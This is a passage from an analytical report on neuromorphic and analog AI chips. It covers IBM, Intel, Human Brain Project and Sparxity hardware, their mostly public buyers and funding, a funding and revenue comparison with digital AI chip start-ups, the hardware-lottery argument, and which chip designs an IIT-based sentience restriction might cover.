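IBM unveiled the resulting chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It has 4,096 cores, each with 256 digital neurons that take up to 256 inputs apiece, for a total of about a million neurons and a little over 256 million connections. The chip draws only about 70 milliwatts, partly because its design is event-based. DARPA reported that it used about a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests.

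Dharmendra Modha, who leads IBM's research on brain-inspired computing, announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that TrueNorth had met DARPA's target of a million neurons. The chip did less well on learning. The programme's name, SyNAPSE, stands for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics, and "plastic" means able to change with experience. But TrueNorth couldn't change its own connections, so developers had to train a network on an ordinary computer and then load it onto the chip.

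TrueNorth also fell far short of IBM's long-term goal, a system with ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. It would take 10,000 chips, drawing 700 watts, to provide that many neurons. Providing the connections would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts, because the goal averages 10,000 connections per neuron and TrueNorth allows 256.

The known buyers were government laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and IBM (2016) announced the sale of a 16-chip TrueNorth system that would run on 2.5 watts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, funded it through its computing programme, and the laboratory planned to evaluate machine-learning applications and study what the hardware could do. Feldman (2017) reported in *Air Force Enlists IBM Research to Build Neuromorphic Supercomputer* that the Air Force Research Laboratory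 was working with IBM on another TrueNorth system. Both laboratories were testing the technology, and neither project is known to have led to larger orders.

### Does IBM sell NorthPole?

Modha's team designed its next chip, NorthPole, to run ordinary neural networks without spikes, but kept TrueNorth's arrangement of many cores, each with its own memory. Modha (2025), in *PNAS*, calls NorthPole an AI accelerator and describes the team as driven more by mathematics than by neuroscience. So the main descendant of SyNAPSE is a digital accelerator that still borrows from the brain mostly the idea of storing information where the computing happens.

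The US military has supported this line of work for more than 15 years, according to DeBole and colleagues, but no total cost is public. The support was unsteady. In DefenseScoop's *What IBM's new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD*, the Pentagon official Maynard Holliday recalls that the previous administration had cancelled NorthPole before IBM's team asked for help in 2021. Holliday's office paid to finish the chip. GlobalFoundries made a small number in New York, and researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere began testing them. Holliday hoped that IBM would use their feedback to make one or two more versions, then produce the chip in volume for military and commercial customers.

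In November 2025 DeBole and colleagues still described IBM's NorthPole chip as a research prototype. IBM had by then put 288 NorthPole cards in one rack and connected it to watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. The rack draws 30 kilowatts and can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 people at once. This is close to a service that customers could pay for, but IBM isn't known to have set a price for it or to sell the cards.

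IBM does sell an AI accelerator card called Spyre, which IBM (2025) describes as a commercial chip with 32 cores for its mainframes and Power servers. IBM Research calls Spyre's launch the biggest victory so far for IBM's AI Hardware Center. Spyre also began as a research prototype, so IBM can turn a laboratory chip into a product when it sees a market. After IBM unveiled NorthPole in 2023, The Next Platform found it odd that the company hadn't pushed its AI chips harder while such chips were scarce.

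Memory is the most likely reason IBM chose Spyre. A NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of memory and can't use any other memory while it runs a model, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier energy test needed 84 cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a freely available model with 120 billion parameters, would need 440 cards in 28 servers. A Spyre card has 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so a bank can try an 8-billion-parameter model on one card.

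In return, NorthPole is very fast. Each user of the 8-billion-parameter model gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 per second, far faster than anyone can read. Such speed could matter more for AI agents, which may generate thousands of tokens between actions. DeBole and colleagues have these agents in mind, and IBM may yet decide to sell the chip if demand for fast answers grows enough.

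### Intel's loan scheme

Intel introduced its digital spiking chip, Loihi, in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021, and let outside researchers find uses for them. Unlike TrueNorth, both can change their own connections while they run. Intel hasn't published the cost of the programme.

Researchers get access to the chips by joining the Intel Neuromorphic Research Community. Membership is free, but applicants must submit a project plan detailed enough for Intel to judge its likely impact (*Join the INRC*). People can also join as affiliates, without access to the chips. By the launch of Loihi 2, Intel counted nearly 150 members, including the carmaker Ford. The research arm of the telecoms company Ericsson later used Loihi 2 in work on making networks more efficient. Interest from such companies is encouraging, but because access is free, it is weak evidence of what a company would pay for the chips.

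Intel also built larger machines for its research partners. The first, Pohoiki Springs, had a capacity of 100 million neurons and used less than 500 watts. Intel made it available over the internet in 2020. The same year, Intel signed a three-year agreement with Sandia, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, which led to Hala Point, a system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it has a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and uses up to 2,600 watts.

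The best scientific result from Loihi 2 so far may be a simulation of a fruit fly's brain. Biologists have mapped the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and a team reproduced the whole network on Loihi 2. Sandia National Laboratories calls this the first realistic simulation of a biological wiring map on neuromorphic hardware. The simulation ran much faster than simulations of the same network on conventional computers.

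Each Loihi 2 chip in Hala Point has room for about a million neurons and 110 million connections, so half a chip should have been enough for the fly brain, but the team needed 12. Some of the fly's neurons have far more connections than others, and each part of a chip has limited memory for incoming and outgoing connections. Capacity figures like "1.15 billion neurons" are therefore a poor guide to how large a brain Hala Point could simulate.

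Intel has long promised on its website to take neuromorphic computing from research prototypes to "industry-leading products over the coming years", but no Loihi product is known to have gone on sale. In 2024, Intel presented Hala Point as a research system and hoped that work on it would make large-scale AI more efficient.

It is unclear whether Intel still funds its neuromorphic work. In 2026 an Intel programme page still presented Loihi 2 as the new generation, five years after its launch. Intel's workforce fell from 108,900 at the end of 2024 to 85,100 at the end of 2025, with more cuts in 2026, according to Fierce Sensors' *Intel lays off some data center group workers amid unit revenue growth*. Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* reports that the company has also closed a 13-person AI research laboratory in Israel.

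This is only indirect evidence about Loihi. A company in that position is more likely to cut a nine-year-old research programme that has no sales than to expand it, but researchers were still publishing new Loihi 2 results in 2026. The most likely explanation is that Intel is supporting existing users but not spending much on a successor.

### Two machines from the Human Brain Project

The EU's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, much of it from the EU. Its founders wanted to simulate an entire human brain, but hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that this was premature. The project changed its leadership and goals, and never simulated a human brain. It did produce detailed brain atlases and a shared research service called EBRAINS, and it spent part of its money on two neuromorphic machines that work in opposite ways.

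The University of Manchester had started designing the first, SpiNNaker, well before the Human Brain Project existed. The machine contains a million simple digital processors of the Arm type found in mobile phones, and each simulates a group of neurons in software. When a neuron fires, its processor sends a message of a few bytes identifying the neuron, and the machine copies the message to every processor that simulates a receiving neuron. Oliver Rhodes, a Manchester researcher, explains in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that processors sleep when they have no spikes to process.

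SpiNNaker was meant as a research tool, and Physics Today reported that it had 450 registered users after more than a decade in operation. Rhodes says that people use neuromorphic systems both to run AI tasks and to model parts of the brain. Keeping data next to the processors limits which algorithms run well, so part of the research is finding algorithms that suit the hardware.

One of SpiNNaker's best results is a simulation of a small patch of the brain's cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. SpiNNaker first ran this model about 20 times slower than a real brain. After a team that included Rhodes reorganised the work, it ran at the same speed as a real brain, which is fast enough for a simulated brain to control a robot or respond to a live camera. Conventional servers have since run the same model even faster. SpiNNaker was useful to science, but without it neuroscientists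 would have had a good substitute for this experiment within a few years.

Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS is harder to replace. Its analog circuits follow roughly the same equations as neurons, with the charge on a capacitor representing the voltage across a cell's membrane. Because the circuits are so small, they run much faster than neurons do. The first version ran up to 10,000 times faster than biology, and the second runs about 1,000 times faster, so it can reproduce a day of brain activity in 86 seconds. The speed is valuable for studying learning and development, which take days or years in an animal.

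The speed comes with limits on size and reliability. Each second-generation chip has only 512 neurons, and its analog circuits all behave slightly differently, so users have to calibrate them. Scientists can get access through EBRAINS, but no company comparable to Sparxity is known to have grown out of BrainScaleS. The Human Brain Project funded it as a research instrument, and it has remained one.

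### From SpiNNaker to Sparxity

SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, did lead to a business. Christian Mayr's group at TU Dresden led the chip's development with the University of Manchester, as part of the Human Brain Project. Each chip has 153 Arm cores and special circuits for machine learning and for simulating neurons. In 2021 researchers from Dresden founded SpiNNcloud to sell systems based on the chip.

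The company kept receiving public support. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that in June 2025 the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds new technology, selected it for €10 million, partly as a grant and partly as an investment in its shares. The company changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026, and in November it closed a funding round that brought its total funding to $90 million. *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the size of the latest round, so we can't tell how much private investors have recently been willing to pay.

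The new name refers to sparse computing, which means skipping the parts of a calculation that don't affect the result. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b, for instance, contains 128 blocks called experts but uses only four of them for any one token, so about 97% are idle. Sparxity wants to build chips that determine what to skip as they run, and is aiming for speeds up to 44 times higher on very sparse models. GPUs can already skip whole experts, so the advantage would have to come from finer or less regular patterns that GPUs handle badly.

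Sparxity claims that its current systems run some calculations 10 times faster and use 18 times less energy on certain machine-learning tasks. Like Mythic's and Rain's claims, these figures apply to selected tasks and may not hold for a customer's whole workload.

Sparxity has shown that it can manufacture chips. It reports more than 70,000 chips across three designs, 12 installed racks and over 30 customers, and says its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. BrainChip expected fewer chips from its first volume run of the AKD1500, and most of those had no announced buyer.

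The 70,000 chips are not all sales, however. TU Dresden (2025) describes a SpiNNaker2 supercomputer with more than 5 million cores, or about 33,000 chips at 153 cores each. If Sparxity's total includes that machine, nearly half of those chips are in a system that grew out of the founders' university research. The company's revenue growth is also hard to interpret because it hasn't published the starting figure. BrainChip's revenue, for example, nearly quintupled in 2025 but was still under $2 million.

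### Who buys the machines?

The largest order known in any detail came from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity (2026) announced the sale together with its new name and valued it at several million dollars, which is probably more than BrainChip's revenue for 2025. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the system, JUBIS, has 656,640 cores. This is exactly 4,320 chips if users can use 152 of the 153 cores on each.

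Jülich is a public research centre. The other buyers that can be identified are similar.

| Buyer | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Giving researchers another type of computer alongside JUPITER | Public research centre |
| Sandia National Laboratories | Exploring uses in nuclear deterrence | NNSA's computing programme |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | Shared access for researchers through a project called THOR | Public university; the US National Science Foundation funds THOR |

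Sparxity has more than 30 customers, and some of the others may be private companies. But it says its customers include some of the world's largest supercomputing centres, which also run mostly on public money. Public bodies have invested in the company too. The EIC Fund and TGFS, a start-up fund backed by the state of Saxony, both took part in its latest funding round. Governments probably provide most of Sparxity's sales and a substantial part of its capital.

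Public purchases can still reflect real demand, because taxpayers get something for their money if Sparxity's systems solve scientists' problems faster or on less power. So far, though, laboratories have mostly bought these machines to study them rather than to get other work done. Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions* describes the SpiNNaker2 work as a way to explore how neuromorphic computing could help the laboratory's missions. The NNSA programme that funds this work also paid Livermore to evaluate TrueNorth in 2016, and ten years and two generations of hardware later it is still funding research into what these computers are good for.

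Sandia also has Hala Point and has tested NorthPole, so one laboratory has used hardware from three of the main programmes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) says that SpiNNaker2's accelerators run AI algorithms more efficiently than GPUs. If that proves true for Sandia's own problems, the laboratory would be well placed to move from experiments to routine use.

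The research market is also small. If Sparxity spent $20 million a year and kept half the price of each $4 million system, it would have to sell ten systems the size of JUBIS every year to break even, and only a limited number of supercomputing centres want to try an unusual machine. This is probably why the company is moving into AI inference, where the customers are data centres.

Sparxity took its first step in that direction in November 2026, when, Stanciuc reports, it signed a letter of intent to put its systems in data centres run by T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary for corporate customers. Rain AI's experience with OpenAI is a reason for caution about such letters, but Sparxity is in a stronger position than Rain was because it already has working systems that T-Systems can test. A paid order from T-Systems would be the first good evidence of commercial demand, although the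 German state is Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder.

Lockheed Martin's investment arm and GlobalFoundries also joined the latest round. Lockheed has also backed Mythic, so far without any known large order.

### Public money now

Current public grants for this research are mostly small. In the United States, GEN reports a $4 million National Science Foundation grant for THOR, a project meant to give researchers across the country access to neuromorphic hardware. Its team also wants easier programming languages, since few people outside the field know how to use these chips. SpiNNcloud supplied the project with a SpiNNaker2 system, the first at an American university. The NNSA hasn't published what it spends at Sandia. Military money also goes to companies and their research partners, including the Air Force's $1.8 million radar project with BrainChip and DARPA's earlier support for the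 work behind EnCharge.

In Europe, the EIC is paying about €3.3 million over five years for the NEQIOS project, which combines analog in-memory computing with circuits that compute with light. It aims to solve optimisation and simulation problems that today's digital and quantum computers cannot. The University of Twente in the Netherlands coordinates the project, and Universität Heidelberg's *Verbundvorhaben* (2026) puts Heidelberg's share at about €500,000. The whole grant averages about €660,000 a year, roughly what BrainChip loses in two weeks. That can pay for a handful of researchers and some test devices, but not for a commercial chip.

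Britain's largest relevant effort is probably Scaling Compute, which the government's research agency ARIA launched in 2024 with about £42 million. It aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold, and it supports analog approaches alongside others unrelated to the brain. Manchester has opened an International Centre for Neuromorphic Systems, which builds on its SpiNNaker work and brings together chip designers and neuroscientists.

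China has built some of the largest machines without publishing what they cost. In 2025 Zhejiang University and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab unveiled Darwin Monkey, a system with more than two billion neurons that uses about as much power as a household. Its builders claim it is the world's largest neuromorphic computer, according to Pereira (2025), *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*. It has nearly twice as many neurons as Hala Point, but the fruit fly simulation is a reason not to give that comparison too much weight. Darwin Monkey's chips are digital, so BrainScaleS is the only one of these large machines with analog neurons.

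## Is their record worse than that of digital AI chip start-ups?

Their record is worse, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The best-known digital start-ups have raised several times as much money as the analog and neuromorphic ones, and one of them, Cerebras, expects more than $900 million of revenue in 2026. The gap is much smaller among firms selling chips for edge devices, and any list of well-known digital firms leaves out many that failed. The best evidence against analog design is that Syntiant, Rain and the British company Fractile all started with analog designs and then switched to digital ones.

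### Seventeen companies

The table covers companies founded by 2023 to sell a new AI processor. The first nine are well-known digital challengers to Nvidia. The other eight set out to build analog or neuromorphic processors and have raised at least $50 million in publicly reported funding. These criteria exclude TetraMem and Innatera, whose known funding is too small or too uncertain, and Prophesee, which makes cameras. The table classifies each company by its original design, even if the company later changed course.

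| Firm | Design type | Founded | Money raised | Revenue or exit | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Digital | 2015 | More than $1.8 billion before listing | $940–960 million forecast for 2026 | Listed, not yet profitable |
| Groq | Digital | 2016 | About $2.6 billion | Nvidia licence worth about $20 billion | Runs AI data centres |
| Graphcore | Digital | 2016 | About $700 million | Sold to SoftBank in 2024 | Receiving new investment |
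| SambaNova | Digital | 2017 | More than $2.3 billion | Revenue unpublished | Valuation of $11 billion |
| SiMa.ai | Digital, edge | 2018 | $500 million | Revenue unpublished | Valuation of $1.45 billion |
| Axelera | Digital in-memory, mainly edge | 2021 | More than $450 million | Revenue unpublished; 500 customers | In talks to raise $400 million |
| Etched | Digital | 2022 | Total unclear | Revenue unpublished | Valuation of $10.3 billion |
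| MatX | Digital | 2022 | More than $500 million | Revenue unpublished | Developing its chip |
| Positron | Digital | 2023 | More than $875 million | Revenue unpublished | Valuation of $5 billion; main chip not yet at tape-out |
| BrainChip | Digital neuromorphic | 2004 | Almost $197 million | $10.4 million from 2021 to mid-2026 | Listed, heavy losses |
| Mythic | Analog | 2012 | About $303 million | Revenue unpublished | First chip available for evaluation |
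| Rain AI | Analog, then digital | 2017 | $53 million | Sold some patents | Laid off nearly all staff in 2025 |
| Syntiant | Analog, then digital | 2017 | More than $100 million | More than 10 million digital chips | Selling chips |
| Sagence | Analog | 2018 | $58 million by 2024 | No known sales | Developing its chips |
| Sparxity | Digital neuromorphic | 2021 | $90 million | Revenue unpublished; one order worth several million dollars | Selling systems |
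| EnCharge | Analog | 2022 | More than $144 million | No known sales | Chip in early access |
| Fractile | Analog, then digital | 2022 | More than $720 million | No sales yet | First chips due in 2027 |

Excluding Etched, the median digital firm has raised almost $800 million, compared with about $120 million for the median analog or neuromorphic firm.

### What the digital firms have earned

Cerebras has by far the strongest sales record in the table. It makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Its core revenue was $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). At that rate, it earns in just over four days what BrainChip earned in five and a half years. It also has a $26 billion backlog of orders, but much of that comes from OpenAI,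 and Cerebras gives its major customers rights to buy its shares, which works like a discount.

Groq succeeded through a deal with its main rival, Nvidia, which evidently valued its design. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in an arrangement reportedly worth about $20 billion. By March Nvidia had launched a product that used the technology, according to Dina (2026), in *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*. Peddie, in *AI processor start-ups*, puts Groq's earlier funding at almost $2 billion, so the deal was worth about ten times what the company had raised. Former engineers are suing the board over who should get the money, as Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*.

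The other digital firms' high valuations are weaker evidence. According to 董's Chinese-language article *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, Intel once discussed buying SambaNova for about $1.6 billion, but the talks failed. SambaNova then raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of about $2 billion, well below the $5 billion it had reached in 2021. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* that by July it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion. In January 2026, SambaNova would have counted as a disappointment in this table.

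SambaNova's chief executive points to $3.5 billion in revenue commitments from a planned cloud provider. Vista Equity Partners, the investment firm behind that provider, is also a SambaNova shareholder, and so is Intel, another customer. The commitments are therefore not fully independent, much like OpenAI's letter to Rain when Sam Altman owned a stake in Rain.

Positron's valuation also rose fivefold between February and September 2026, when it raised $875 million. Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*, notes that its main chip had not reached tape-out and that its performance claims came from simulations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, reports that Etched is valued at $10.3 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With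 Nvidia* (2026) reports that MatX is worth several billion. Neither Etched nor MatX has published revenue. These valuations mostly show how much investors want an alternative to Nvidia in data centres, and are weak evidence of whether digital start-ups make better products than analog ones.

Graphcore shows how badly a well-funded digital firm can do. In 2022 it reported revenue of $2.7 million, about half of BrainChip's, and a pre-tax loss of roughly $205 million. Harold (2026), in *Europe's AI chip moment*, says it struggled commercially before SoftBank bought it in 2024.

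### Comparing only edge devices

Most of the digital firms in the table sell to data centres, while most of the analog and neuromorphic ones have aimed at edge devices. A fairer test compares the digital edge-device firms SiMa.ai and Axelera with BrainChip, Mythic, Syntiant and EnCharge.

The digital firms are still ahead, but their lead in funding falls from more than six times to less than three. SiMa.ai has raised $500 million since 2018 for chips that run AI in robots, drones and cars (Dina, 2026, *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*). Axelera has raised more than $450 million, including debt and grants (Dina, 2026, *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*).

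Their sales are harder to compare. Axelera had shipped to 500 customers by February 2026, which is a much better sign than Mythic's handful of known testers, though some of those customers may have bought only a development kit. Neither Axelera nor SiMa.ai has published a revenue figure. Syntiant has the largest known sales volume of these six firms, at 10 million chips, all of them digital.

Investors also seem to expect more from the digital firms. SiMa.ai's valuation is almost three times what it has raised, whereas BrainChip's shares were recently worth about what shareholders had put in. In 2026 Analog Devices agreed to pay $1.35 billion for Alif, which makes small controllers with digital AI accelerators. No analog or neuromorphic processor company has announced a sale near that price.

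This comparison includes only two digital firms, so one bankruptcy could reverse the result. Still, the comparison suggests that a good part of the original gap came from the choice of market.

### What holds back every newcomer

Any new AI chip has to compete with Nvidia's software as well as its hardware. Developers have spent nearly two decades writing programs with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and customers who change chips may have to rewrite and retest their programs. Electronic Design's *Is It Make-or-Break Time for AI Processor Startups?* (2026) calls Nvidia's software "all-but-unassailable" and says better programming tools often matter more than a higher peak speed. That puts start-ups that advertise mainly on TOPS per watt at a disadvantage.

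Mistakes in hardware are also expensive. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker (2020) puts the typical cost of a next-generation chip at $30–80 million and the development time at two to three years. At those prices, Rain's $53 million would have paid for one chip at most. Mythic's oversized first chip delayed the company by more than half a year. A company with SambaNova's funding can get a chip wrong and try again, and SambaNova planned to release its fifth-generation chip in 2026. So the digital firms' larger funding is partly a cause of their success as well as a result.

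Long sales cycles like the one that hurt Mythic are less of a problem for data-centre start-ups. They can install their own chips and sell access over the internet, so customers never have to learn to program the chips. Groq now runs 13 data centres on this model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% in a year, to $142 million for the quarter, while its hardware revenue fell from $97 million to $69 million. Selling access avoids much of the software problem, but it doesn't work for a drone or a hearing aid, where the chip has to be inside the device.

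### What holds back these designs in particular

Analog chips have the added problem of low precision. This can make a model less accurate, as in the Llama simulations, so a customer has to check whether each model is still accurate enough on the chip.

Developers can often recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining the model with artificial noise, so it learns to tolerate the chip's errors. This extra work may be minor for a small network that will run unchanged in a car for ten years, but it is a serious burden for a language model that its users will replace in six months. Spiking chips have a similar drawback, because developers must either convert an ordinary network or train a spiking one from the start.

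The programming tools are also harder to write. A digital start-up can test its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, by comparing the chip's answers with exact ones. On an analog chip, a wrong answer could come from a software bug, a memory cell that has drifted or ordinary noise. Peddie's *Mapping the $85B AI Processor Landscape* describes edge companies building tools to fit models onto analog units without losing too much accuracy, and neuromorphic groups writing separate compilers for spiking networks. These companies usually have less money than digital start-ups to pay for the extra work.

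Digital chips keep improving. If an analog chip is three times as efficient as digital chips when its design begins, and digital efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the advantage will last about four years. Developing the chip takes two or three years, and getting it into a customer's product takes at least one more, so the advantage may be gone by the time sales begin. Digital start-ups also have to compete with improving chips, but they can adopt each new manufacturing process, while Mythic's flash cells are limited to much older ones.

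### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software people already have, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and most of the other necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. The processors of the time were good at running long sequences of varied instructions but poor at multiplying large matrices.

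The solution was graphics chips, which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations in parallel. In the 2000s researchers found that these chips could train neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The earlier failure of neural networks had been poor evidence about how good the idea was.

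Specialised chips for neural networks existed well before that, including an analog chip from 1991. Hooker considers it promising but says it was short-lived because it needed custom silicon, each revision cost too much and no consumer market existed to pay for it. For decades, specialised chips also had to compete with ordinary processors, which improved so quickly that the next generation could wipe out a specialised chip's advantage. Hooker lists analog in-memory and neuromorphic chips among the directions that still struggle to find funding because they aren't immediately profitable.

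Once hardware suits one kind of model, researchers may develop that kind further, leading chipmakers to optimise for it again. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an unusual design for recognising images, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI accelerators built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that in generative AI, hardware designed for transformers could similarly hold back alternatives such as models that produce a whole text by gradually refining it.

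If Hooker is right, commercial failure is weak evidence that a technology is inferior. Suppose 80% of start-ups with a better design fail, compared with 95% of those with a worse one. Someone who initially gave a design a 50% chance of being better should lower that to 46% after one company using it fails, and to 30% after five independent failures. But analog companies faced many of the same obstacles at the same time, so their failures aren't independent and should lower the estimate by less.

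The argument can excuse only so much. Hooker's historical examples are mostly ideas that eventually succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the neglected ideas that were bad. Hooker also accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Researchers also have some influence over the outcome. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that they can help create a market for new kinds of hardware by writing algorithms for them in advance. Intel's research community has been doing this for Loihi for years, but it has not yet led to a commercial Loihi product.

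The argument also fits neuromorphic chips better than analog ones. A spiking chip works best with networks that few people train, so its position resembles that of neural networks in the 1980s. An analog in-memory chip multiplies matrices, which is what today's most popular models need. The lottery therefore favors Mythic and EnCharge, and their difficulties have more to do with precision, tools and money. The digital start-ups also had to overcome Nvidia's software, so the lottery can't fully explain why some of them did so much better than the analog and neuromorphic companies.

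### The firms that are missing

The digital half of the table lists companies that were famous in 2026, most of them because they had recently raised a lot of money. Electronic Design counted 146 AI processor companies at the end of 2025, only six of which had raised more than $1 billion each. It forecast that 40% of the independent suppliers would disappear within a year or two. Peddie's separate count of 163 companies includes 17 that have filed for a stock market listing and 21 that have found a buyer. A sale can still disappoint investors, as Graphcore's did.

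There are far more digital start-ups than analog ones, and the best performer in a larger group will usually do better. Six companies out of 146 is about 4%. If every AI chip start-up had a 4% chance of raising $1 billion, whatever its design, there would be roughly a 70% chance that none of a group of eight would raise that much. The eight firms in the table have all raised at least $50 million, so their chances should be higher than 4%. But even if each had a one-in-eight chance, the probability that none would raise $1 billion would still be about a third.

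It would be better to choose the companies before knowing how they turned out. An article in JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, names nine start-ups that spoke at a chip conference several years ago, including BrainChip, Syntiant, Untether AI and Flex Logix. Untether, which made digital chips that computed next to their memory, closed in 2025 after AMD hired its engineers. Analog Devices bought Flex Logix. Most of the others are private and publish little. BrainChip looks much less unusual among these start-ups than it does beside Cerebras and Groq.

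BrainChip is listed, so it has to publish its losses every half-year, whereas a private company can announce a partnership without disclosing its sales. This probably makes BrainChip look worse than private rivals with similar results. Mythic and EnCharge are private, so their sales could be better or worse than they appear, but a start-up that had won large orders would have a strong reason to announce them.

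The comparison also depends on how the table classifies companies that changed designs. Fractile first explored analog in-memory computing, but Harold reports that its latest design is understood to compute digitally, with memory stacked directly above the processor. Fractile raised $720 million in November 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. If the table sorted companies by their current designs, the analog and neuromorphic group would lose Fractile, its biggest fundraiser; Syntiant, its biggest seller; and Rain, its clearest failure. The group would then appear to have attracted less money and fewer customers, but also to have failed less often.

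Analog design gets no credit for those two successes under either way of sorting, since both came after the switch. The switches are better evidence against analog design than a bankruptcy would be. A company can run out of money for many reasons, but these companies had worked on analog circuits and chose digital with their own future at stake. Their reasons may not apply to every product. Syntiant's networks were small enough to fit in digital memory, and Rain wanted a design that could move to newer manufacturing processes. Fractile hasn't publicly given its reasons.

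Some founders make the same choice before they start a company, so they would not appear in any count of failures or switches. Evangelos Eleftheriou worked on analog in-memory computing at IBM, then co-founded Axelera, which does in-memory computing digitally. There is also some movement toward analog. Unconventional AI, founded in 2025 and so too young for the table, raised $475 million in its first round to develop brain-inspired computers that may use analog circuits. That is more than Mythic has raised in 14 years.

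## Which of these chips would a sentience restriction cover?

A rule that followed IIT closely would cover almost nothing that companies now sell in quantity. The clearest candidates are BrainScaleS and DYNAP-SE, research chips whose analog neuron circuits act on one another in loops. Mythic's and EnCharge's analog chips do their arithmetic in one direction, so the rule seems no more likely to cover them than a GPU. It is unclear whether it would cover digital neuromorphic chips such as Akida and Loihi 2. A broader rule against anything "neuromorphic" or "analog" would affect most of the companies in the earlier sections.

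### What the neurons are made of

In a digital neuromorphic chip, a neuron is mostly a set of numbers in memory. Each TrueNorth core has one circuit that updates its neurons in turn, and Loihi 2's cores work similarly. SpiNNaker2's processors use software to step through their assigned neurons. Akida computes each layer of a network from stored weights. These chips pass signals between cores as small digital messages.

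Mythic's and EnCharge's chips use analog arrays only to multiply matrices, and they have no neuron circuits. Digital circuits supply the inputs, store the results and control the order of the multiplications.

In BrainScaleS and DYNAP-SE, by contrast, each neuron has its own analog circuit, whose voltage varies continuously. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) describes an experiment on DYNAP-SE. The researchers put two groups of neurons on separate cores, connected the neurons within each group in loops, and linked the groups. By adjusting the connections, they could switch the network between a "blackout" and replaying a stored sequence of activity.

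Labels are a poor guide to these differences. SynSense's products include DYNAP-SE, which mixes analog and digital circuits, and Speck, which is digital. Chandaria and colleagues say that neuromorphic chips running spiking networks have no central clock, and suggest that components such as memristors could physically bind memory and processing. Their description fits some designs, but SpiNNaker2's processors run on ordinary clocks, and none of the four digital chips above uses memristors.

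### Following the feedback

Under IIT, a chip's wiring matters more than whether its signals are analog. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce a comparison of two networks, each with six on-off units and no analog parts. The network with mostly one-way connections has a Φ of 0.48, while the one with dense feedback has a Φ of 11,452.

In a Mythic array, the current through each cell depends on the input voltage and the stored weight, but it changes neither of them. Ideally, the cells don't affect one another, so the array alone should have a Φ of zero. In practice, neighbouring wires disturb one another slightly, but engineers try to suppress this because it causes errors. Running a language model requires feedback, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next. That loop passes through converters, digital memory and a control processor, much as it would on a GPU, so if GPUs are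 safe under IIT, Mythic's chips probably are too.

Rain's original design would be judged differently because its currents flow in both directions. A ban on analog computing, however, would cover both Rain's network and Mythic's multiplier.

Feedback is necessary for a high Φ, but it isn't enough. The 117-unit computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed sends data from its registers through a selector circuit and back, yet it breaks into small complexes. BrainScaleS and DYNAP-SE could break up in a similar way, because their analog neurons send spikes to each other over shared digital routes, which might act as bottlenecks.

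Whether a restriction covers a chip can also depend on how its operator sets it up. A one-way network on BrainScaleS would have no neural feedback, but it could still imitate a network with loops for a limited number of time steps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 statement of IIT, gives an example in which chains of extra units pass along the earlier states that the loops would have carried. An operator could therefore comply with a ban on feedback by using more hardware, though the amount needed would grow with the number of steps.

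Leaving a chip idle, however, would not make it safer. Marshall and colleagues explain that under IIT, a silent neuron still contributes to consciousness as long as it could fire. An event-based chip waiting for input would therefore count as much as a busy one.

### Are digital spiking chips ordinary computers?

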